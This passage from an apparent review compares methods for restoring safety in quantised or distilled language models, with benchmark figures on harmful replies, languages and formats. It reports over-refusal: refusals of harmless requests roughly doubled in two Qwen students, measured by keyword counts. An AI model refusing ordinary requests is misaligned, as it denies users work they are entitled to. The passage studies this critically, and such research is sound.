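| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
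| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 99.9% |

The students learned very little of the teacher's over-refusal. The researchers conclude that they have none, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 18 to 32 in one Qwen model and from 11 to 22 in the other. These two models also gained the most in safety. Chance could explain part of the increase. So could the automated count, which treated any reply containing phrases such as "illegal" or "not recommended" as a refusal. The requests were ordinary, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the test did not measure how the students treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

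How much ability the model lost depended on how it picked its tokens. When Llama-3.2-3B always chose the most likely token, its average on five ability tests fell from 63.6 to 62.9. When it sampled tokens at random at a temperature of 1, the average fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

The choice of tokens matters. When the researchers used an unsteered model's replies to choose the tokens, most were line breaks, and Llama-3-8B's harmful replies on one test rose from 1% to 75%. Training on the whole vocabulary instead of the 50 tokens lowered scores in mathematics and programming. The researchers did not try 50 random tokens. The student and teacher are the same size, so the experiment does not show whether a smaller student would learn refusals as easily.

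### Requests, languages and formats outside the repair

A repair is more useful if it also protects behaviour that its data did not cover. The table compares the data used in each repair with the tests run afterwards.

| Method | Data used in the repair | Safety or bias tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wee and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | SafetyBench, AdvBench |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | AdvBench, part of StereoSet, general text | Bias in five languages, including another part of StereoSet; safety in three |
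| Chen and colleagues | UltraChat; harmful examples in some runs | AdvBench |
| Tan and colleagues | BeaverTails (harmful requests), harmless requests | AdvBench |
| *SafeSteer* | PKU-SafeRLHF (harmful requests) | PKU-SafeRLHF and six other sets |

Most of the gains therefore extend to prompts that the repair did not use. But AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, which are the easiest to recognise. *SafeSteer* covers a wider range of tests, and its results are more mixed. On SORRY-Bench, harmful replies fell from 19.3% to 7.3% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 19.6% to 18.9% in Llama-3.2-3B.

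Only Al Hakim and colleagues compare languages, and they found that quantisation harmed safety most in Korean and Arabic, although the harmful requests that guide their choice of weights are in English. Chen and colleagues give the broadest evidence on formats. Their repair reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 5.5% in NF4, from 35.2% to 6.0% in another 4-bit format, and from 19.2% to 5.2% in an 8-bit format. The 19.2% rate before repair is hard to reconcile with other studies, in which 8-bit copies behaved almost like their originals. Wee and colleagues tested only one format and leave copies with 16-bit activations to future work.

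Over-refusal is easier to test than these papers suggest. Xu and colleagues, who studied rounding of the key–value cache, calibrated their repair on their own prompts and checked for over-refusal on a separate set of 450.

Audio codecs have a similar limit. Engineers could design encoders to reduce pre-echo because they knew that castanets caused it, but a model of human hearing does not protect the part of a bee recording that reveals a swarm. Likewise, a calibration set full of requests for bombs and malware may not preserve a language model's tendency to answer "I don't know". An experimenter could measure this limit by leaving one kind of harm and one language out of the repair, then testing both. A second copy, repaired the same way with the same number of harmless prompts, would serve as the control.
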